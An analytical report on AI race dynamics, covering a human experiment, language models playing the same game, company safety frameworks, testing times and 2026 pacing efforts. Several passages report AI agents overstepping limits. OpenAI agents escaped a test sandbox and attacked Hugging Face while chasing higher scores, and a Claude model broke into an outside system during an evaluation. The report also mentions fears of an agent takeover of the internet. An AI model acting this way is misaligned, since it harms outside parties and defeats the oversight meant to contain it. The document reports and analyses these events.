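Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90% risk. The gamble players picked barely predicted how they would play the race.

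The researchers then added the 10% version because a revised theoretical model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups. However, the groups played months apart and contained different kinds of people, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The effect of risk is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, other differences between participants, and the influence paired players have on each other.

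The researchers found the results about rivals later, when they looked for other patterns in the same data. In the main version of this analysis, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose gap to the opponent was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high (e<sup>0.640</sup>, where 0.640 is the coefficient), with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 2.8. For example, such a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

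The order matters because researchers who search their data for patterns will often find one by chance. If they check 20 patterns that are pure noise, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) that at least one will pass the usual test of significance. The effect of the opponent's move would still be significant after a correction for 20 such tests, since a result that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. It is also plausible, because people in other repeated games often copy their opponent's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

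The evidence on falling behind is much weaker, although the paper's title is based on it. In the analysis that gives the 1.9, the effect of race position is not significant (p = 0.113). It becomes barely significant (p = 0.048) when the researchers also account for each player's first move, and even then the effect is clear only when both players have just chosen Safe. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, probably because many of them had got ahead by choosing it.

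The registered plan also specified a different statistical model, which gives each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play. In that model, an Unsafe last move by the opponent multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by only about 1.3, and the effect is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The model may understate the effect, since two players who keep copying each other's Unsafe moves will look like a pair that is simply prone to them.

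Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. They could have tested for causation by pairing people with a computer that chose Unsafe in random rounds.

### The evolutionary model

To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han modeled a population of players who copy each other's strategies. The model has four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, or open with Unsafe and then do the same.

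A player using strategy B compares its average earnings, *f*<sub>B</sub>, with those of a player using strategy A, *f*<sub>A</sub>, and switches to A with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−β(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Here β is how strongly earnings guide the choice. Players also sometimes switch strategy at random, at a rate called the mutation rate.

With β at 2, simulated players almost always switch to a strategy that earns even five points more. The model then predicts that they choose Unsafe about 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, which is very different from what people did. The researchers matched the typical Unsafe rate in each group much better by raising the mutation rate to 5% and lowering β to 0.01. At that value, simulated players switch to a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time.

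The fit is weak evidence about how people reason. If players picked among the four strategies at random, they would choose Unsafe half the time, and the actual players chose it 56% to 64% of the time. A model of mostly random choice with a slight tilt towards higher earnings will produce similar figures. The researchers also chose the copying strategies after seeing that players responded to each other, so the fit can't independently confirm that they do. The revised model correctly predicted more Unsafe play at 10% risk, though the difference in nationalities could explain some of that.

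### The same race with AI models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models each play the same game against copies of itself. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The paper calls them frontier models, but most are small and cheap, and only Opus 5 had recently led the rankings.

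Their behaviour ranged widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Sonnet 5 22%, Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time and the Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with a full breakdown (the figures for people leave out the first round):

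| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it also played Safe at 60% risk. These choices give two players who play the same way their highest expected scores. At 10% risk, two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61 points each, compared with 59 if both play Safe, but at the higher risks they score far more by playing Safe. A pair of Opus 5 players therefore looks more like a single company than two companies racing each other.

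Pham and colleagues also sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, while nearly all of Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's games fell into two. The comparison is a little unfair, because 60 games by one model are more like 60 games by one person than games by 60 different people. But it means that copies of one model are a poor substitute for a varied group of people, even when the average is the same. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its next move, while for people and Sonnet 5 the opponent's last move was the most useful predictor.

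Instructions affected the models' choices far more than people's measured attitudes to risk affected theirs. Telling a model that it ran a very risk-seeking company, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results of a simulated race between AI models may therefore mainly reflect how the researchers described the companies.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions that required updating the state of the race after a move. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

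The researchers ran races with three, four and five players using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was far higher than in its two-player games, but the payments and instructions had also changed, so the added players may not be the cause. When given no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed with its position.

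### From players to companies

The human experiment gives fair support to the idea that seeing a rival take a shortcut makes people more willing to take one themselves. This is close to the testing version of the trigger claim, in which a rival's release leads a company to shorten its safety testing. But the experiment's rules create much of the pressure. The researchers made unsafe work 50% faster, and nobody has measured how much time an AI company saves by testing less.

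The rules also favour risk-taking by players who are behind. A player with no hope of winning should always choose Unsafe, because it pays more in every round and a loser can't suffer a setback. In Kassab and Xie's patent race, effort cost money and the loser got no prize, which is probably why followers tried least. An AI company that is behind also has high costs, because it pays heavily for computing power, but unlike a loser in this game it can still suffer from its own accidents.

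A serious AI accident could also hurt rivals, customers and the public, while a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. The game could therefore overstate or understate how reckless companies would be. Companies bear only part of the harm they might cause, which could make them more reckless than the players, but they can also lose from a rival's accident, which gives them a reason not to provoke one another.

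The stakes were also small. A person may happily gamble £2 in a 20-minute game with a stranger they will never meet again, whereas companies have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations, and their leaders can talk to each other. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* says that the project behind the experiment also aims to test penalties, rewards and safety agreements, which would bring the game closer to the choices companies had in 2026.

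*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents three facilitators' reflections on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. The companies usually ended up racing each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. However, the game's designers set it up to resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The findings also rest on the facilitators' memories, with no comparison group.

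Every participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment faced a competitor under the same rules, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. A version with a single player racing against the clock would allow that comparison, which is impossible to make in the real industry.

The experiment cannot show whether real releases trigger other releases, because it contains no releases. Both players move in every round, and neither can move before the other. They also see exactly how safely the other has just behaved, whereas developers can learn from a real release what a rival's model can do but much less about how it was tested. An experiment on releases would have to give each player a finished product and let them decide when to launch it, with a computer rival that launches early in randomly chosen games and does not launch in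 the others.

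## Safety rules, testing records and expert judgement

Players in the simulated race could see each other's choices, but outsiders have to judge how careful AI developers are from companies' published safety rules, scattered evidence about testing, and what insiders and experts say. The rules give the strongest evidence, since one company has written that it loosened a rule because of its competitors. There is much less evidence on testing times, the subject of the testing version of the trigger claim.

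### Rules that depend on competitors

Many large developers publish a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. Four of the five leading American developers mention other companies' models in theirs. The wording in this table comes from OpenAI's summary of its 2025 framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

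| Company | Effect of competitors on the rule | Wording | Date | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower a requirement if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" | April 15, 2025 | To respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape" |
| Anthropic | It will delay a highly capable model only while it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Appendix added February 24, 2026, quoted from the July version | The total risk depends on every developer |
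| Google | It considers which models are already public when it judges a new model's risk | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | In the version of April 17, 2026, and possibly earlier | Some safeguards help society only if every developer has them |
| Meta | It compares each model with similar ones from other companies | "reference class" | April 8, 2026 | To predict a model's abilities and risks |

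OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. Before lowering a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. It would also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. The promised announcement should let outsiders tell if OpenAI ever uses the clause. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

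The same framework has also slowed OpenAI down, because its rules on cyber risk were one reason for the Astra delay in August 2026.

Anthropic added its clause when it withdrew its commitment to pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), that commitment covered both training and release, and Anthropic says it applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In February 2026 the company replaced it with plans it expects to carry out whatever other developers do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone.

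The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Both requirements apply only to models that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic said in November that it had met the acceleration threshold, so the requirements may already apply.

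Neither situation seems likely to arise soon. OpenAI and Google are within a few points of Anthropic on the public indexes, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that they will fall behind. The other situation requires good evidence about every competitor. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of satisfying Anthropic, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41%. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it did delay training one model over security concerns, but in those cases the decision is up to the company.

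When a model is good enough to help with, say, a cyberattack, Google decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. One factor, even in ordinary circumstances, is whether similar public models have few safeguards, because Google's own model would then add little danger. An open-weight release can permanently lower the standard, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the stricter security rules in the same update, but criticised Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

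Meta's reference class is milder. It helps the company predict what a new model can do and which tests it needs, but doesn't in itself permit weaker safeguards.

### The dispute over pausing alone

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. An executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

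The argument depends on how much more careful the pausing company is than its rivals, and every company is inclined to think of itself as the careful one. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The careful one's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other two have a 15% chance each, so the average is 11.7%. If the careful developer drops out and the others change nothing, the chance rises to 15%. A pause would then make the world safer only if it led the others to reduce their own risk by more than about a fifth. If all three were equally risky, dropping out would not raise the risk.

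The argument also assumes that one laboratory's pause doesn't slow its rivals. In Gan's model of three equally careful laboratories, one laboratory's restraint slows the other two somewhat and lowers the chance of catastrophe.

Critics worry that each company will use the previous company's exemption to justify its own. Suppose five companies each refuse to add more than 10% to the existing risk, and each counts earlier companies' releases as part of that risk. After all five have released a model, the risk could be 61% higher (1.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.61), although none of them broke its rule. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival limits how far it can loosen its safeguards, but that limit depends on how protective the rival is. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it came out.

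Such a clause also weakens any promise meant to influence rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, which is hard to do if the commitment lapses once the firm loses the lead. But a conditional promise can hold an agreement together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slow pace because each does so only while it sees the other doing the same. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar, but it takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence that they are careful. A rival that is careful but secretive would therefore release Anthropic from the promise, just as a reckless one would.

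The change may also have affected Anthropic's stated policy more than its conduct, if the company would have broken the old promise under pressure anyway. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself, but he preferred that it drop the commitments openly rather than silently.

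Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its change, so the change is good evidence that competition can loosen a rule. It does little to show that one release triggers another, because Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### How long companies test

When OpenAI published its competitor clause in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These reports are the most direct evidence for the claim that rivals' releases lead developers to cut testing, but they concern one company and predate the fast releases of 2026. Shorter reviews also don't show that a rival caused the change, since OpenAI may have become more efficient or simply more eager to sell.

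More frequent releases make long tests harder to fit in. In Segreto's figures, Anthropic's average gap between releases has shrunk to 29 days, a quarter of its 2024 length. A team that tests one model at a time can't spend longer than that on each model, on average. To give each model 60 days of testing in 2026, Anthropic would need to test about two at once. The figures show how much faster or larger the testing operation had to become to avoid shortening tests. They don't prove that tests got shorter, because Anthropic could have added staff and small updates need less work than new models.

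Frequent small releases can also bypass safety rules without breaking them. Google conducts a full assessment of dangerous abilities before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is clearly more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for the model's safety. Under this policy, a company may therefore do one full assessment for five small improvements, rather than the five it would do for five separate models.

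Anthropic's Risk Reports, its most thorough documents, have a similar weakness. They assess all its models together and can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic releases a model about every 29 days, so a report can be one model out of date when it is published. The company also publishes a system card for each model and can update a Risk Report between editions, but it says it holds system cards to a lower standard.

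Companies have given reasons other than competition for changing their testing and security rules. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of improvements to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. On May 14, 2025, it decided that the security standard for its more dangerous models need not cover theft by sophisticated insiders, because so few employees could steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The timing suggests that the launch influenced the rule, but it isn't evidence that a rival prompted the launch. According to Fortune, OpenAI's 2025 framework made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

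Whether safety reports arrive late can be hard to measure. Kahn reported the launch of Meta's Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and the model's safety report (Meta, 2026) is dated April 28, 20 days later. But the April 28 file may be a revised version, since Meta had already mentioned the report in a post on launch day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta promises such reports "in a timely manner", which doesn't specify a number of days.

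To settle whether rivalry shortens testing, researchers would need to know how many people tested each model and four dates: when testers received a nearly final version, when they finished, when customers got the model and when the first safety report came out. With data on a few dozen models, they could compare test periods that began just after a rival's launch with those that began in quieter weeks. The dates would also reveal a common trick, in which a company keeps the test period the same length but starts it before the model is finished.

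Other evidence suggests that testing has improved. In 2025 OpenAI began publishing reports on its safeguards in addition to its existing reports on dangerous abilities. Anthropic now requires outside review of its Risk Reports for highly capable models, and Meta has promised to describe the time and resources spent on its evaluations. Three outside organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. In a September 2026 essay calling for slower progress, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Six METR staff had such access by mid-October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November.

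These measures improve the quality of testing but don't guarantee enough time for it. The number of days spent testing is also an increasingly poor measure of effort, because AI systems now do much of the checking. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had broken into a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation, its fourth such incident. The company then expanded its search for similar incidents to about 481 million transcripts (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). No human team could read that many in any test period.

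The January break-in, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, is a concrete example of what a test period can miss. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and identified the break-in seven months later. A few more weeks of testing might have revealed it, but only if someone had looked at the right transcripts.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

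Coxon's testimony is narrower than the coverage suggested. The headline on Huamani's article gave him three years at "the lab", but he spent most of that time at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. He worked on pre-training, so he may have seen little of the testing that precedes a release. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would later, because he thought the pressure to race forces a company to cut corners in overseeing its models. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

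He had less to gain than most critics because he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. But he kept his shares in OpenAI, which he criticised in the same terms.

Neither company replied immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The fullest answer from inside the company was a personal post by Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science (making AI systems behave as intended). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

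Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. He gave no example of a shortened test or a skipped safeguard. He thought that even holding progress at its current speed would help, but that companies that agreed to this would risk breaking competition law.

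Benton was better placed than Coxon to know how Anthropic handles safety. He was also about to join an organisation that does the independent assessments he was calling for, so his new job fits his argument, though he may equally have taken it because he already held that view. The three accounts are not independent confirmations, since Hubinger was replying to Coxon and used to manage Benton, who wrote his post because of Coxon's resignation.

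They are credible evidence that people inside Anthropic feel trapped. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. That belief could speed up a company even if it were false. But none of the three named a rival's release that shortened a test. The closest example is still the employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2.

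### What 272 experts said

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts how dangerous competition between AI developers is. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and from academia, industry, government and civil society. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 79% of participants completed all of them.

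The panel rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", defined in the survey as developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, every expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert who put 4 points on negligible, 12 on minor, 32 on substantial, 35 on severe and 17 on catastrophic would have a mean rating of 3.49.

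The panel rated competitive dynamics as the most severe of the 24 risks, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at about 7% if they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

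| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts apparently think competition is easier to manage than the other two risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks with the highest starting figures had the most room to fall, which would make them look more manageable than they are. That can't explain this result, because competitive dynamics started lower than the other two and fell by about as many points. But each expert imagined their own set of practical measures, so the figures don't show which ones would work.

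The ratings are weak evidence on whether the trigger claim is true. The survey's description already assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were judging how bad that would be, not whether it happens. The risks also overlap. A catastrophe that began with a race would probably involve a dangerous ability or a cyberattack, so adding the percentages together would count some risk twice.

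The threshold for a catastrophe is also rather low. A loss of more than $100 billion qualifies. Alphabet's shares lost about that much value in a day after Bard's mistake about the telescope, although the experts presumably had lasting damage in mind.

The choice of raters probably pushed the figures up. Experts assessed only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it. When the whole panel chose its three biggest concerns, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. Some participants also nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that, in earlier research, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The survey is therefore decent evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of its size.

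### Whether companies can compete on safety

Amodei has long hoped that competition could instead improve safety. In his September essay, he described Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top, in which a careful company's commercial success would force others to copy its precautions to keep up.

Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, Google became the third frontier company to adopt one in May 2024, and METR, a nonprofit, now lists twelve. However, OpenAI acknowledges in a later governance document that it drew partly on METR's proposal for such policies. OpenAI also cites frontier safety laws, and companies that must publish safety plans by law would do so without any race.

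Anthropic's rules also allow competition to raise its safety standards. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. The embedded evaluators may be another example of such competition, since OpenAI announced its agreements two months after Anthropic committed to the idea. But both companies had just had embarrassing security incidents, so shared alarm could explain the sequence as easily as competition.

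But weaker rules can spread too. OpenAI published its competitor clause in April 2025. Anthropic had hoped to raise the industry's standards by example, but ten months after OpenAI's change it tied its own pauses to what competitors do. Neither company has said it copied the other.

In its policy, Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it plans to do alone. For models that could replace the world's leading specialists in designing a biological weapon, it recommends that developers meet roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Alone, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses. Once AI can automate AI research, it recommends controls strict enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plans for that stage include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its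 development work and more testing, and it says it broadly expects to lead the industry.

A race to the top works best for safeguards that customers notice. A bank will pay more for a model that stays within the permissions it has been given. But if a developer prevents thieves from stealing a model and using it to design a virus, the bank benefits no more than anyone else, and it can't easily check that the model is secure. Rivalry therefore gives companies little reason to spend money on the precautions that matter most in a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suggest liability rules and compulsory insurance, which would make developers bear more of the cost of a catastrophe.

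## What happened when companies tried to slow down in 2026

If each model release triggers the next, a company that holds back should take some pressure off its rivals, and they should slow down too. In 2026 several developers paused training, delayed models or promised to go more slowly. Outsiders could look for signs that rivals slowed down in response, but this was a rough test because most of the pauses were short, rivals' plans stayed private, and competitors can see a launch more easily than a pause in training.

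### The July break-in and the petition

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 and said the agents had been trying to score higher on the test.

Sam Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a pause in reinforcement learning, a general slowdown in development and a halt to work on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased research model behind most of the agents. Delaying Astra probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but shelving the research model cost none because OpenAI had never meant to sell it.

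No outside rule required these pauses, and OpenAI's main rival kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on July 24, but it must have planned that launch before it heard about the break-in. Claude Fable 5.1 is better evidence because it came out on September 1, two weeks after OpenAI publicly explained why it was holding Astra back. Anthropic was already ahead on the main public index and still released a better model.

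The US government had meanwhile kept some models from customers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. Unlike any voluntary pause, these measures applied to both companies, but they restricted only who could use finished models and did not limit how fast the companies built new ones.

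On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who led safety work at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

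According to Axios, OpenAI helped word the statement, and the signatories said no laboratory could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In its message of support, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The statement is good evidence that people who know their companies' plans feel unable to slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that each release triggers the next, since the signatories described rivalry in general rather than any particular release.

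Government officials responded with meetings and letters. The White House met AI companies on August 4 to discuss reviewing models before launch, and kept the details private, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). On September 4, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

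### Amodei's plan and the launches ten days later

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

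In 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause, and no company complied. Amodei thought then that a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research.

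His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the plan's first step, which doesn't limit speed. The second step would set limits, which could cover the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government mediation or waivers of antitrust law. No government had given the permission that the second step depended on.

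Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Altman later added that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Rivals therefore responded to Amodei's essay by copying the step that did not require them to slow down.

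Ten days after the essay, on September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of each other. Anthropic defended its launch by saying it had put Opus 5.5 through its most rigorous alignment testing so far. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both companies presented the new models mainly as cheaper versions of their existing ones. Nolan, who reported on the launches, judged that the new models were not frontier models because they were not a major step up in capability.

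That judgement is about half right. GPT-6 Sol and Luna were offshoots of Astra, which OpenAI had already released. But Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1, then tied for first on the Artificial Analysis index. That makes Opus 5.5 a frontier model in the usual sense, and it beat Fable 5.1 on the coding test ProgramBench. Anthropic also gave it the stricter safeguards it had reserved for Fable, which suggests the company considered it about as dangerous. Still, the best available performance rose little, if at all, on the day of the launches.

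The timing doesn't show hypocrisy either. Anthropic can't have built and tested Opus 5.5 in ten days, and Amodei had asked for slower gains in capability, not fewer products.

However, cheaper models can speed up development even if they are no more capable. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5, so the same budget buys about two thirds more work. If developers use some of that extra work for experiments and code for their next models, the price cut speeds up development slightly. The effect is probably larger for outside developers than for Anthropic, whose researchers have more capable internal models.

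The September launches suggest that companies can agree on the need for caution and still compete as hard as before for customers.

### The White House accord and the autumn releases

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump. Each company is expected to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, assign an internal team to check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator test them, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement.

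The accord sets no limit on how fast a company may improve its models or how much computing power it may use. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that it is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks before he signed, and he could sign this accord without changing his mind. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

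Audits could still weaken the pressure to cut testing. If every company has to pay for an outside audit and wait for the result, a careful company falls less far behind its rivals. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single way of testing. A company in a hurry could choose a quick audit, and its rivals would have no easy way to tell.

Employee-like access also turned out to be narrower than it sounded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but argues that neither has fully delivered on them, partly because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

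AI developers kept releasing products without waiting to see whether the accord would work. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI presented a range of new products at its developer conference on the day of the signing. The next day, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to specialists. Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon followed by November 18.

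Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after Amodei's essay and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a clear lead, so companies couldn't defend these releases as merely cheaper. Anthropic had probably done much of the work on the model before Amodei called for a slowdown, but it still chose to release it, and OpenAI and Google chose to release theirs.

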